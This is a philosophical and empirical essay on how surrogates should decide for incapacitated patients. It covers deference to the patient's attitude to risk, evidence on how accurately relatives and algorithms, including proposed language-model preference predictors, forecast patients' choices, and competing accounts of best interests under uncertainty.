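Thoma asks what Bovens means by appealing to responsibility. If he means that the brother will feel terrible should the gamble fail, the brother could count his own distress as one more bad outcome. But then he would be choosing partly for his own sake, and the question was how to choose for hers. Thoma concludes that Bovens must instead mean that these feelings are fitting because the choice of risk attitude is up to the decision-maker.

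This leads to Thoma's main objection. If the brother may choose the risk attitude, nothing so far explains why he may only choose one more cautious than his sister's, and not a bolder one. A surrogate can also feel responsible for missing a chance. Thoma imagines the brother saying that he can't let his sister lose her one chance of a minimally decent life on his watch.

Thoma takes the idea for this reply from the philosopher Lisa Hecht, who argues in *Permissible Risk-Inclination in Other-regarding Choices* (2021) that a decision-maker may sometimes pick an option for another person that is riskier than the alternative and worse on average. The decision-maker has to be able to justify the gamble to that person however it turns out, and Hecht thinks this is easier when all the options are bad. For example, a patient might face severe pain for the rest of her life under the standard treatment,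 while an experimental one will probably make things slightly worse but might free her from pain. If it failed, her surrogate could still tell her that it was her only chance of escaping the pain. Hecht's argument is about people whose risk attitude nobody knows, so Thoma extends it when she uses it against Bovens.

Bovens could reply that causing a loss is worse than failing to secure a benefit, which would give him the asymmetry he needs. Polman and Wu discuss a psychological version of it, in which people feel worse about causing bad outcomes for others than they feel good about causing good ones. But the reply doesn't fit the two treatments very well, because choosing Treatment 1 for a bold patient also causes a loss, and that loss is certain. The brother would be taking two years from her so that he doesn't risk being the one who took eighteen.

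### If the gamble pays off

Thoma thinks the dispute depends on what kind of attitude a risk attitude is. In her test case, the brother takes Treatment 2 for a sister who would have chosen Treatment 1. The gamble pays off, and the sister wakes up with no years lost. The test is whether she has still lost anything.

On Buchak's account, the sister got everything she wanted, even though her brother went about getting it differently than she would have. The only thing she wants for its own sake is years of life, and her utilities already measure that completely. Her risk function only describes how she goes about getting those years, much as one traveller allows three hours to get to the airport and another allows one.

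The philosophers Orri Stefánsson and Richard Bradley would say that she has lost something. In their theory, people care about chances as well as outcomes, so the sister can want to avoid a 10% chance of losing 18 years in itself, just as she wants to avoid losing the years. Her brother exposed her to that chance, even though things turned out well. Paul Weirich also thinks people can dislike an option's riskiness for its own sake, though he doesn't regard a love of risk as rational.

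If Stefánsson and Bradley are right, a brother who already defers to what his sister values would need a special reason not to defer to what she values about chances as well. This holds whether he defers because her values show what is good for her or because he respects her autonomy.

The first of those reasons fails on Buchak's reading, because the brother who takes the gamble is pursuing his sister's good in a reasonable way. Mogensen agrees that if risk attitudes aren't about the value of outcomes, it's hard to see why someone who cares only about good outcomes should defer to another person's risk attitude. He thinks such deference belongs in a broadly Kantian morality, where people owe one another justifications they could accept.

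Respect for autonomy might still require the brother to respect how his sister pursues her ends. Thoma doubts this, and gives the example of a shopper who always takes the left-hand one of two identical lettuces. Handing her the one on the right would not disrespect her. If the sister's caution were like this habit, her brother would have no obligation to follow it.

Caution does seem more important than a habit with lettuces, since a careful person may think of carefulness as part of who she is. Buchak and Dylan Murray compare risk attitudes to plans or resolutions. In their view, the sister has decided how much weight to give the worse possibilities. A person is under some pressure to stick to her own resolutions, since that is part of governing her own life. But Thoma points out that the same pressure may not apply to someone acting for her. If a woman resolves to get up at five every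 morning, her brother isn't bound to wake her at five while she is in hospital.

The test can also miss complaints that don't depend on a loss, because it is applied to the sister after the uncertainty has gone, when only outcomes are left to compare. If somebody secretly bets a friend's rent money on a horse and wins, the friend is no poorer but can still object. The brother, unlike the gambler, has the authority to decide, so his sister's complaint would have to be that he misused it by taking a risk he knew she would refuse. The deferential and permissive views differ on whether that is a misuse, so a "no" to Thoma's question removes one argument for deference but not the argument from autonomy, though that argument is not very secure.

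People may also have different kinds of risk attitude. One patient may dread the 10% chance for weeks, while another has simply got used to playing safe. Thoma allows that one person may have both kinds of attitude. A surrogate might then have to defer to only part of the sister's caution, and Thoma thinks the two parts would be hard to tell apart in practice.

### Deferring only to what the patient endorses

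In *Patients, doctors and risk attitudes* (2023), the philosopher of medicine Nicholas Makins tries to defend deference without settling what risk attitudes are. He considers a doctor who can't tell whether a patient has a mostly harmless condition or a severe and disabling one. A treatment cures the severe condition but has unpleasant side effects for everyone who takes it. Giving the treatment is the safer option because the result is certain to be middling, while withholding it leads to either the best result or the worst. So the doctor's decision depends partly on a risk attitude, and studies Makins cites have found that doctors' own risk attitudes affect what they do.

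Makins starts from a view that few people in medicine dispute, that doctors should go by the patient's view of how good or bad each outcome would be. The two usual reasons are autonomy and the patient's welfare, on the ground that satisfying people's preferences either is what makes their lives go well or is good evidence of it. Makins argues that both reasons also apply to risk. Patients' risk attitudes help determine what they would choose, so a doctor trying to approximate that choice needs to take them into account. Patients also have preferences about the risks they run, so if satisfying their preferences is good for them, satisfying these should be too.

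Makins then raises two counterexamples to his own argument. One patient always makes the cautious choice about her health and dislikes this about herself, because she sees that she misses some benefits she could get only by taking risks. The other is a habitual gambler who takes risks with everything, including his health, and wishes he didn't. Makins thinks a doctor would make a serious mistake by copying either patient's risk attitude. He proposes that doctors defer to the risk attitude a patient endorses on reflection, or would want to have. This resembles the endorsed life approach that Phillips and Wendler recommend to surrogates.

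The change also helps him with Buchak's view. Some people make decisions by listing pros and cons, but a doctor deciding for such a patient doesn't have to write a list. If caution is only a method of making decisions, the doctor might not have to copy that either. Makins answers that people can have desires about their own methods. If a patient wants to be a cautious person, the doctor can respect that desire, even if caution itself isn't a desire. Makins also has doubts about Buchak's view. Weiss Goitiandia, in *Should Doctors Take More Risks When Treating Risk-Seeking Patients?*, quotes him as suggesting that patients who prefer one concrete medical option to another because of its risk seem to be expressing a desire about the prospects themselves.

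### The patient who wishes she were braver

The *Journal of Medical Ethics* published several commentaries in the same issue as Makins's article, and the most useful for a surrogate is Alice Kelley's *Higher-order desires, risk attitudes and respect for autonomy* (2023). Kelley distinguishes patients who endorse their own risk attitude from patients who wish they had a different one, whereas Makins treats them alike. Kelley accepts that autonomy and welfare may support deferring to the patient's risk attitude in the first case, but she finds it less clear that they do in the second.

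Both of Makins's counterexamples are of the second kind. They make it plausible that a doctor shouldn't copy an attitude the patient regrets, but they don't establish that the doctor should adopt the attitude she wishes she had, which Makins also needs to show. She has never lived with that attitude or acted on it when she faced real choices. If neither attitude has authority, the surrogate has no attitude to defer to and is left with the required and permissive views.

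The choice also depends on how much bolder she wants to be. Suppose her risk function is r(p) = p². If the exponent k were 1.2 instead of 2, she would be much bolder but would still choose Treatment 1, and she would switch to Treatment 2 if k were 1.1. Hardly anyone could say so precisely how much bolder they wish they were. The gambler's surrogate has an easier decision in this example, because Treatment 2 is right for the gambler as he is and would still be right if he became risk-neutral. The surrogate needs to reconsider only if the gambler wishes he were risk-averse.

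There is a stronger case for deferring to the sister who recovered from her anxiety than to Makins's over-cautious patient, because the sister had actually become bolder. If she was also glad of the change, her brother can defer to an attitude she both had and endorsed, which is Kelley's first situation.

### Too much deference, or too little

Makins (2023) replies to the commentaries in *Defending deference* and picks out two common themes. One is whether his view defers to patients too much or too little. The other is how a doctor could find out what a patient endorses.

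Ryan and Blumenthal-Barby (2023), in *Reconsidering risk attitudes*, doubt that doctors could easily discover or verify a patient's higher-order risk attitudes, such as whether she approves of how cautious she is. They mention a patient who would like to be more careful but has never said so and isn't comfortable saying so. These attitudes are even harder to establish when the patient is incapacitated. Debrabander (2023), in *On the elusiveness of higher-order risk attitudes*, also questions whether doctors can identify them. Makins points out that financial planners, management consultants and governments already have methods of measuring risk attitudes, so medicine should be able to develop something similar. But measuring how cautious someone is doesn't show whether she approves of being that cautious.

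Ryan and Blumenthal-Barby also object that the levels of endorsement have no theoretical limit. A patient might be cautious, wish she weren't, and wish she could stop worrying about it. This seems their weakest point, since few people have settled views beyond the second level.

Their last objection, which is more serious, is that Makins's view is more paternalistic than it looks, because it counts a risk attitude as autonomous only in the limited cases where the person has reflected on it. Many cautious people have never asked themselves whether they approve of being cautious. If a doctor may ignore their caution for that reason, Makins's view protects them less than simple deference would.

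Makins could adopt a weaker rule, under which doctors follow the risk attitude a patient has shown unless she has disowned it. They wouldn't copy the attitude of the regretful patient or the regretful gambler, but they would still respect the attitudes of people who never thought about the matter. However, Makins answered Buchak by pointing to the patient's desire to be cautious, and an unreflective patient has no such desire. If caution is only a method, doctors following the weaker rule would be copying a method that the patient never cared about, and Makins would need another reason for that.

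*What about the reasonableness of patients' risk attitudes?* (2023) makes the opposite objection, that Makins defers too much. Makins leaves well-being undefined, and so seems to ignore that an objective measure of health could conflict with what the patient prefers. The commentary also disputes the idea that a doctor should try to decide as if he or she were the patient. That is a fair point about a doctor whose patient is awake, because the patient can decide and the doctor has a different job. It is a weaker objection to a surrogate doing so, because a surrogate's job is to stand in for the patient.

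But the worry about reasonableness also applies to surrogates. A patient might be willing to give up 2 years of life for certain to avoid a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 18, a risk that shortens her life by about a week on average. If she fully endorses her caution, the endorsement test would let her brother give up the two years on her behalf. Makins notes that people may make choices for themselves that others think irrational, but he leaves open whether someone else should make such choices for them. A defender of deference has to answer that question. The obvious answer is to defer only within reasonable limits, but that brings back a small part of the required view.

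Tumilty (2023), in *Autonomy requires more curiosity less deference to risk*, objects to deference in mental health care for a different reason. Deferring to a patient's risk attitude may cut short the conversation in which a clinician would learn what the patient wants and why. The commentary favours a relational view of autonomy, in which people work out what they want partly through their relationships with others. A woman whose obsessive-compulsive disorder makes her avoid every small danger might call her precautions excessive one day and sensible the next. Someone who talks to her over several weeks will understand her better than someone who records her answer and complies. This is good advice for her psychiatrist, but her surrogate can use it only if he had those conversations before she lost capacity.

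Even if someone clearly endorses her own caution, that may not be enough to justify copying it, because she may not want others to be cautious on her behalf. Thoma gives the example of a cautious person who would tolerate, or even like, a more daring person acting for her. Makins could accommodate her by asking which risk attitude she wants others to use when they act for her. But if she would leave that choice to her brother, a rule meant to defer to her risk attitude would require him to use his own.

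## How accurately surrogates and algorithms predict a patient's choice

A brother who wants to defer to his sister has to work out what she would choose. In 2006, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler reviewed the evidence on how well relatives do this and found that surrogates predicted the patient's choice correctly about 68% of the time. They drew out the implications in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007).

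### Where the 68% comes from

In all 16 studies in the review, researchers described a situation in which the patient was unable to make decisions, asked the patient whether he or she would want a particular treatment, and separately asked the surrogate to predict the answer. In one scenario, a stroke has left the patient in a coma and on a breathing machine, and after a few months the doctor thinks recovery is unlikely. The question is whether doctors should try to revive the patient if his heart stops. Across the studies, 2,595 surrogate–patient pairs gave 19,526 paired responses to 151 scenarios. More than 90% of the scenarios concerned a treatment needed to save or sustain life.

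Random guessing would be right half the time on a yes-or-no question, as Howard, Rivlin and colleagues (2022) note in *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*. Compared with that, 68% is poor but better than chance. Always giving the most popular answer is harder to beat. In one national survey, 75% of 1,311 American adults said they wouldn't want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery, so a stranger who answered "no" for all of them would be 75% accurate. An accuracy figure therefore means little unless we also know how divided the patients were.

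The method also can't show what patients want once they are incapacitated, because by then nobody can ask them. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, point out that waiting to ask doesn't solve the problem. If doctors withhold treatment and the patient dies, she can't say whether they were right. If she recovers, the illness may have changed her views, so her answer may not be the one she would have given before. They suggest comparing predictions with what people say shortly before losing capacity and, if they recover, afterwards. This would be closer to the real situation, but not the same.

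People's answers also change while they still have capacity. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their end-of-life preferences unpredictably, so even a surrogate who remembered every answer a patient once gave would make mistakes. The article also claims that surrogates do no better than chance, but the 68% figure contradicts this if chance means a coin toss. However, real surrogates may do worse than the ones in the studies because they have to take in medical facts while frightened or grieving.

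Surrogates' accuracy doesn't seem to have changed much since 2006. Clayton, Supiano and colleagues (2024), in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, reviewed studies published up to the end of 2022 and found a median agreement of 71%, with the middle half of the results between 64% and 75%. Some of these studies are old enough to have been in the earlier review, so the two figures aren't independent. The full range was 33% to 100%, but the 100% came from one arm of an experiment with only 14 pairs, in which surrogates watched a video of a patient with advanced dementia before making their predictions.

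### Predicting oneself

Surrogates often assume that the patient wants what they themselves would want, an error psychologists call projection. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* (Hammami, Abuhdeeb and colleagues, 2019) measured this error at a hospital in Riyadh. Ninety pairs of relatives each ranked 47 statements about the end of life by importance, first for themselves and then as they thought the other would. The predicted rankings correlated at 0.68 with the predictor's own ranking but only 0.42 with the relative's real one. Part of the 0.42 came from relatives resembling each other, and the correlation fell to 0.26 after the researchers controlled for the predictor's own views.

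The participants didn't seem to notice how little they knew. Three quarters called themselves familiar or very familiar with their relative's healthcare preferences. Spouses were the most confident, but siblings were better at predicting both the rankings and which outcomes the other person would find acceptable. The study included only 30 pairs of each kind, and the participants were mostly healthy, with an average age of 35, so this is a weak reason to prefer a sibling to a spouse as a patient's surrogate.

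Projection can be a reasonable way to predict a patient's choice. A brother who has never heard his sister mention feeding tubes can start from his own opinion, since they grew up in the same house. But he predicts wrongly when her opinion differs from his, which is when asking what she would have wanted matters most.

Even a surrogate who predicts correctly may not act on the prediction. In *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019) asked 153 people in Britain who were in romantic relationships to imagine a life-threatening illness with a burdensome treatment. If the treatment worked, it would restore the patient's current health. If it failed, the patient would be bedbound in one scenario and permanently unaware in the other, and refusing it meant death. The researchers varied the chance of success from 90% to 10%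 and noted where each participant switched from accepting to refusing. Participants chose for themselves, chose for their partner, and predicted what their partner would choose.

Participants predicted that their partner would accept treatment at about the same chance of success as they would themselves. But when they decided for their partner, they accepted treatment at a chance of success 6.7 percentage points lower than they would for themselves, and 4.8 points lower than they thought their partner would. They therefore chose more treatment than they believed their partner wanted. Their predictions still influenced these decisions, and their own preferences did too, even after the researchers controlled for the predictions.

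### Talking about it, and choosing who decides

Shalowitz and colleagues found that neither choosing a surrogate nor discussing your wishes with them, the two standard pieces of advice, made the surrogate's predictions more accurate. Surrogates whom patients had chosen were no more accurate than the next of kin whom state law would have appointed, perhaps because many people would choose the same relative anyway. Doctors were less accurate than either group.

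The evidence on discussion is more mixed than that result suggests. Among the studies Clayton and colleagues list, one from 1998 with 300 pairs found that the odds of a correct prediction were 1.89 times as high when the patient had spoken about end-of-life care in detail with the surrogate. A much larger one, from 2008 with 2,750 pairs, found that surrogates were less often *uncertain* when patients had discussed their preferences, but no less often wrong. Batteux and colleagues found something similar. People who had talked to their partner felt that they knew the partner's wishes better, and people who felt this were more confident in their decisions. But their decisions were no closer to their own predictions. (The researchers didn't question the partners, so they couldn't test whether the predictions were right.)

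Discussion may improve a surrogate's accuracy only if it is detailed. A patient who says "I wouldn't want to be a vegetable" makes a surrogate confident without telling him what to do about a 20% chance of recovery. Discussion may still be worth having for the surrogate's sake. In one study that Howard and colleagues cite, a third of people deciding for a relative in intensive care developed symptoms associated with post-traumatic stress, as did nearly 82% of those who made end-of-life decisions.

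### One rule for everybody

If relatives are wrong about a third of the time, a statistical rule might predict patients' choices as well as they do. Shalowitz and colleagues tested this with a very crude rule, which predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and otherwise predicts refusal. It uses no information about the patient's age, religion or history. When a scenario described the odds only in words, the researchers had the rule predict acceptance if the description was positive and refusal if it was negative.

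In the same scenarios, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates 78.4%. Both did better than 68% because the researchers had to leave out many scenarios, and the remaining ones were probably easier, with familiar conditions such as coma.

So the surrogates, who had known the patients for decades, were not measurably more accurate than a rule that ignored who the patient was. Their knowledge could still have been useful, because the rule and the surrogates can be wrong about different people. The rule is wrong about every patient who wants to be kept alive in a permanent coma. A daughter who knows that her father holds this unusual view can be right about him, even if she assumes that he shares her opinions on other questions. If the rule and the surrogates do make different mistakes, a surrogate who consults the rule could be more accurate than either alone.

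### Training a model on one person

Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, trace how the idea later developed. In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a fuller predictor based on large surveys. Respondents would give their age, gender, religion, education, values and experience of illness, and say which treatments they would want in various scenarios. A statistical model would then find respondents similar to an incapacitated patient and estimate the probability that the patient would accept a given treatment. Clinicians could use the estimate as an aid to discussion, as a weak default that the surrogate could overrule, or as a strong default that could be overruled only for a compelling reason. In 2018 Lamanna and Byrne suggested an "autonomy algorithm" that would also use health records and social media activity.

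Critics objected that what similar people want isn't the patient's own view. Brian Earp and colleagues responded in 2024 by proposing a personalised patient preference predictor, or P4. Developers would take a large language model already trained on general text and fine-tune it, or train it further, on the patient's emails, blog posts, health records and perhaps social media. Patients could add answers to hypothetical scenarios or take part in experiments designed to reveal their values. Ideally they would agree to all of this before losing capacity, and they could exclude any source. When a decision came up, doctors and family would describe the situation to the model and ask what the patient would prefer.

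The closest thing to a test of such a system doesn't use a language model. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke, Schopp and colleagues, 2025) used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model was trained on demographic data, a second on information likely to be in health records, and a third on richer information about individual preferences. All three predicted better than the participants' partners did. The best accuracy was 70.6%, averaged over five rounds of testing on people the model hadn't been trained on. This is a real improvement on a rule of thumb, but it concerns one question about one treatment, and it isn't clear that a personalised model with about 70% accuracy has captured what each individual wants.

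Earp and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that they hadn't yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype of the P4. No published study seems to have trained a language model on a patient's own records and compared its predictions with that patient's treatment choices and a relative's predictions. So there is no accuracy figure to report for the most debated version of the idea.

Its defenders rely instead on an experiment outside medicine. Researchers at Stanford and Google DeepMind interviewed 1,052 people for about two hours each and had language models simulate them from the transcripts. On questions from the General Social Survey, an American survey of attitudes, the simulations matched people's answers about 85% as well as people matched their own answers two weeks later. Earp and colleagues say something like 85% accuracy would be much better than most human surrogates achieve.

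The simulation's 85% can't be compared directly with the surrogates' 68%, because it is the simulation's accuracy divided by the rate at which people repeat their own answers two weeks later. If people repeat 80% of their answers, a simulation that scores 85% matches 68% of their original answers (0.85 × 0.80), the same as the surrogates. The real consistency may be higher or lower than 80%, and political attitudes may be easier or harder to predict than medical choices. A fair comparison would have both predictors answer the same questions about the same people, scored in the same way.

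### Is a correct prediction enough?

One objection would apply even to a perfect predictor. Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, who also worked on the Swiss study, argued in 2024 that respecting a patient's autonomy requires applying her personal reasons, which someone learns by knowing her. A language model might produce the right answer without applying those reasons. It might also rely on the opinions most common in its general training data, which would be worst for patients with unusual views.

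Earp and colleagues reply that it helps to know whether Grandpa would want treatment with less than a 25% chance of full recovery, even if nobody knows why. They add that a language model can produce reasons for people to check, such as an email in which the patient wrote that he would never want to live as a friend's father did after a stroke. That email would be excellent evidence whether a language model or a search engine found it. Such a system may prove most useful for finding forgotten statements and showing them to the family, which doesn't require anyone to trust a prediction.

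Funer and Hempeler raise a different objection, which they take from Buchanan and Brock. An advance directive is evidence of what someone wants, but it is also a decision that authorises others to carry it out. A prediction can't do that, however accurate it is. Funer and Hempeler accept that predictors may be useful when there is no directive, but they would rather see AI help people to write one. Earp and colleagues answer that decades of campaigns for advance planning have achieved little, and they cite a review that found no evidence that such planning influences medical decisions at the end of life. Two of their critics, Ballantyne and Style, suggest combining the approaches. The predictor would draft a directive while the person still has capacity, and the person would correct and approve it, so that the surrogate would later be following the person's own decision.

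The autonomy objection matters less to a surrogate who follows the best-interests standard, because the patient's preferences are central to that standard too (*Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, 2025).

Responding to a critic named Schwan, Earp and colleagues say that the P4 should set aside a morbid fear of needles, as the endorsed life approach does, rather than reproduce whatever the patient would in fact have decided. But the usual test, as Broström and Johansson complained, scores a prediction against what people say in an interview. A model that copied the fear would do better on that test than one that set it aside, as the P4's designers want. Researchers would need to find out what participants endorse on reflection before they could score the P4 fairly.

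### Bias and cost

A predictor learns from records that hospitals made for their own purposes. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) warns that these records often contain less information about the preferences of marginalised patients. Its example is do-not-resuscitate orders, which are less common among Black and Hispanic patients in the United States than among white patients. Cultural differences and historical mistrust of medicine each explain part of the gap. A model that learned this pattern might correctly predict that a Black patient would want resuscitation, but treat a reaction to past mistreatment as a settled value. If the model ignored ethnicity, it might recommend less treatment than many of these patients want.

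Language models add biases of their own. *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o gave biased answers to a substantial proportion of questions about pain relief, access to care, advance planning and where patients prefer to die. The bias appeared across ethnicity, age and diagnosis. The researchers wrote the questions to provoke bias and didn't ask the model to predict a real patient's choice, so the result shows a risk but not how often bias would change a prediction. Fine-tuning on one person's writing might reduce the problem, but the model would rely more on its general training if that person had written little.

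Howard and colleagues heard similar worries when they interviewed 26 people who had recently made medical decisions for an incapacitated adult. The participants, 14 of whom were African American, came from four American hospitals. Some feared that a predictor would be biased against minorities, or that hospitals would use it to deny expensive care. A hospital could do the latter without tampering with the model, by consulting it only when a family asks for costly treatment.

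Even so, 21 of the 26 moderately or strongly supported using a predictor, provided it made surrogates more accurate. One said it would give her a road map instead of a blank sheet of paper. The other five wouldn't use one because they had decided based on the patient's best interests rather than trying to predict a choice. Many participants also thought surrogates should control how decisions are made, including whether to consult a predictor, even if the patient would have wanted something else. This position is awkward for a supporter of substituted judgment, who would be following the patient's wishes about treatment but not about how to choose it.

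The 2026 defence of the P4 proposes that its use be optional, that surrogates and doctors stay responsible for the decision, and that families receive counselling about what the output means. The P4 would be used by default if the patient is known to have wanted it. These safeguards would limit the misuse of predictions, but they depend on families feeling free to disagree. Some critics doubt that a distressed relative could easily resist a direct, numerical answer from a machine. The case for a predictor is stronger when a patient has no relatives, because the alternative is a decision by doctors, who have predicted patients' choices less accurately than families have.

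### Did anyone measure attitudes to risk?

Hardly any of these studies measured how much risk patients would accept. Most asked for a yes or no to a treatment, and many gave the odds only in words such as "unlikely". Starke and colleagues predicted a single decision about resuscitation. The 1% rule is even less sensitive to patients' attitudes to risk, since it gives everyone the same threshold and treats a 2% chance of recovery the same as a 90% chance.

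In *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*, Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2020) gave 12 older couples, together for an average of 41 years, the kind of decision later given to their 153 online participants, and added a scenario in which a failed treatment led to death. They compared the odds at which people switched for their partner with the odds at which the partner switched. Surrogates misjudged their partner's threshold in every scenario, and their errors were 14 or 15 percentage points larger when failure meant living bedbound or unaware than when it meant dying. The couples hadn't been told to follow their partner's wishes, but most said in interviews that they had tried to.

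Even a threshold isn't a risk attitude, because it also depends on how bad the person thinks each outcome is. Suppose that treatment either restores health or leaves the patient permanently unaware, and that refusing it means death. Give restored health a value of 1 and death a value of 0. Two patients, Anna and Beth, disagree about the value of being unaware and have different risk functions in Buchak's theory:

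| | Value of being unaware | Risk function | Accepts treatment if the chance of recovery is above | Choice in Thoma's example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | −1 | r(p) = p (risk-neutral) | 50% | Treatment 2, the gamble |
| Beth | −1/3 | r(p) = p² (risk-averse) | 50% | Treatment 1, the certain loss |

Anna accepts when −1 + 2p is above zero, and Beth accepts when −1/3 + (4/3)p² is above zero. Each condition holds exactly when p is above one half, so the two women give the same answer at every probability. A surrogate or an algorithm could predict all of these answers correctly without identifying Beth as the cautious one, even though Anna and Beth would choose differently in Thoma's example.

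The same ambiguity affects the finding that people accept more treatment for a partner than for themselves. Batteux and colleagues describe such choices as cautious because they preserve the partner's chance of living. But in these scenarios the result of refusing treatment is certain, while accepting it is a gamble. The participants may have been more willing to take risks for their partner, or they may have thought their partner's death was worse than their partner did.

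*The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) describes an experiment that tested whether language models respond to a patient's stated values, including high or low tolerance for risk. Researchers gave four models clinical cases with a statement of those values and had each model rate how aggressive its recommended treatment was. The experiment did not test whether a model can discover an attitude to risk that nobody has stated, which a surrogate for Beth would have to do first. The surrogate would need to know several of her choices among gambles and, separately, how she valued the outcomes.

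## What serves a person's interests when outcomes are uncertain

A surrogate who sets aside risk attitudes, because Anna's boldness is so hard to tell from Beth's caution, will often still have to decide which gamble is best for the patient. Ranking the possible outcomes isn't enough to settle that. Everyone can agree that losing no years of life is best for Thoma's unconscious patient, losing 2 is worse, and losing 18 is much worse. Her brother can't work out from that ranking alone whether the certain middle outcome of Treatment 1 is better for her than the gamble in Treatment 2.

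The same gap appears throughout ethics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* gives the example of a rule that it is always wrong to kill an innocent person. Someone who accepts the rule still has to decide whether it is wrong to take an action with a minuscule chance of killing one. "Best interests" must also be extended to cover risk, and there are at least four ways to do this.

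### The highest average

The simplest is to say that the best gamble is the one with the highest average good, which for the sister is Treatment 2.

In *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, Zhao argues for choosing the option with the best average outcome, without assuming that caution is a mistake in a single emergency. In one example, a disease has infected 1,000 people. One response has an even chance of saving all of them or none, and another is certain to save 400. Many people would choose the safe response. But if officials face this choice 100 times, with independent results, and take the risky response every time, there is less than a 3% chance that they will save fewer people overall. The average advantage grows in proportion to the number of decisions, while the spread of possible totals grows only with its square root. Over a long enough series, everyone except the extraordinarily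 cautious would therefore prefer the risky policy. The decisions don't have to be alike, as long as they are independent and none has far higher stakes than the rest.

Zhao then argues from the series to the single decision. Someone who chooses the safer option each time, though she would rather take the option with the higher average every time, ends up with a series she didn't want. He recommends "resolute choice", which means adopting the best plan for the whole series and sticking to it even when a particular decision looks unattractive by itself. He argues similarly that if we would all prefer a world in which everybody follows the average, none of us has good grounds for making an exception for ourselves.

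Zhao concedes that resolute choice may not lead to the highest average for someone who has few decisions left, or for someone facing one decision whose stakes far outweigh the rest. The sister may be in both positions. If her risk function is r(p) = p², and we score a whole series of choices as one gamble, she would need to face roughly 230 independent choices like Thoma's before she preferred to take Treatment 2 every time. No one could face that many choices with 18 years at stake in each. The argument is more convincing for small decisions. A guardian who looks after someone for thirty years may make hundreds of decisions about minor side effects or a few days of discomfort, and if he chooses the safe option every time, he will probably leave the person worse off.

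The argument about everyone's decisions has more cases to average over, because many surrogates face choices of this kind. If 10,000 patients had Treatment 2, they would lose about 18,000 years between them, compared with 20,000 under Treatment 1, and the chance of losing more years in total with Treatment 2 would be about 0.01%. Yet each patient would still have a 10% chance of losing 18 years. An insurance company can reduce its risk by selling many policies because it keeps the sum of the results, but patients can't pool their years of life. Buchak (2016), in *Why high-risk, non-expected-utility-maximizing gambles can be rational and beneficial*, makes this reply to an imagined researcher who wants to overrule risk-taking patients because a safer policy would leave them better off in total. So Zhao gives a health service a good reason to follow averages, but he gives the brother much less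 reason to think that Treatment 2 is better for his sister.

### The worst-off future self

The brother could instead treat his sister's ten possible futures as separate people and give extra weight to the worst-off, as Buchak does when she defends her Risk Principle. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* reports that Luc Bovens also describes caution on another person's behalf this way. If all ten count equally, Treatment 2 is better, because the total loss is 18 years, compared with 20 under Treatment 1. Treatment 1 becomes better once the worst-off of the ten counts for more than 1.125 times as much as each of the others.

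That is an extra 12.5%, so even a mild concern for the worst-off future is enough here. An unlimited concern would be absurd, because the brother would have to give up two years of his sister's life to spare her a one-in-a-million chance of losing 18 years.

It is unclear how much we can conclude from comparing the sister's possible outcomes to separate people. When a policy harms one person so that nine others can benefit, she can complain that she was harmed for their sake. If Treatment 2 goes badly for the sister, nobody else gets the years she lost, because the nine better outcomes didn't happen to anyone. She can still complain that her brother took too big a risk, but the comparison was supposed to help him decide whether the risk was too big.

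Thoma objects that this concern should still apply once the brother knows his sister's attitude to risk. Buchak begins to answer this objection in her HIV paper, where she suggests that a risk function can be understood as a person's own view of distributive justice among her possible future selves. On this view, a bold sister has already decided how to divide good and bad prospects among those selves, and her brother needs a view of his own only when he doesn't know hers.

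This explains why knowledge makes a difference, but only by giving the sister an authority over her future selves that nobody has over other people. If she has that authority, the brother is following her attitude, or a substitute for it when he can't find out what it is, rather than protecting her worst-off future self because fairness requires it.

### The person's own attitude to risk

Buchak defends a more direct role for the person's attitude when she discusses early studies of possible HIV cures. Some of these studies appear to expose participants to too much medical risk for the benefit they offer them. She asks why anyone volunteers and whether researchers should let them.

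Some volunteers may care so much about advancing research, or about no longer taking pills every day, that the study has a good average value for them after all. Others may overestimate the chance of success, perhaps because of how researchers described the study. But a volunteer can also count everything he cares about, get the odds right, see that the average is unfavourable, and still want to take part because he gives the best outcome more weight than its probability.

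Suppose a study offers a 10% chance of a benefit worth 8 and a 90% chance of a harm worth 1, while staying out is worth 0. The average value of joining is −0.1. In one of Buchak's illustrations, a risk-inclined person gives the best tenth of outcomes a weight of 0.2. For him, joining scores −1 + 0.2 × 9 = 0.8, so he should join. Her risk-avoidant person gives the best tenth a weight of 0.01, so joining scores −0.91 for him.

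Buchak claims that joining can be in the bold volunteer's best interests, and not merely something he has a right to do. Some people care more about a long life and others about physical abilities, and most of us accept that this affects which health outcomes are good for them. She thinks the same is true of how people trade better possibilities against worse ones. If no option is better however things turn out, then on her view which one serves a person's interests depends on that person's attitude to risk. Treatment 1 is therefore best for the sister if she is cautious enough, and otherwise Treatment 2 is.

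If Buchak is right, the traditional test of what a reasonable person would want has a serious defect, because reasonable people can require different balances of risk and benefit. She recommends that research ethics committees approve a study if *some* reasonable people would want to join, and that researchers then screen out volunteers who are too cautious for it. She worries that committees may deny bold people a chance that is good for them, and that researchers who don't ask carefully may enrol cautious people in a study that is bad for them. A surrogate who consults an imaginary reasonable person could make either mistake.

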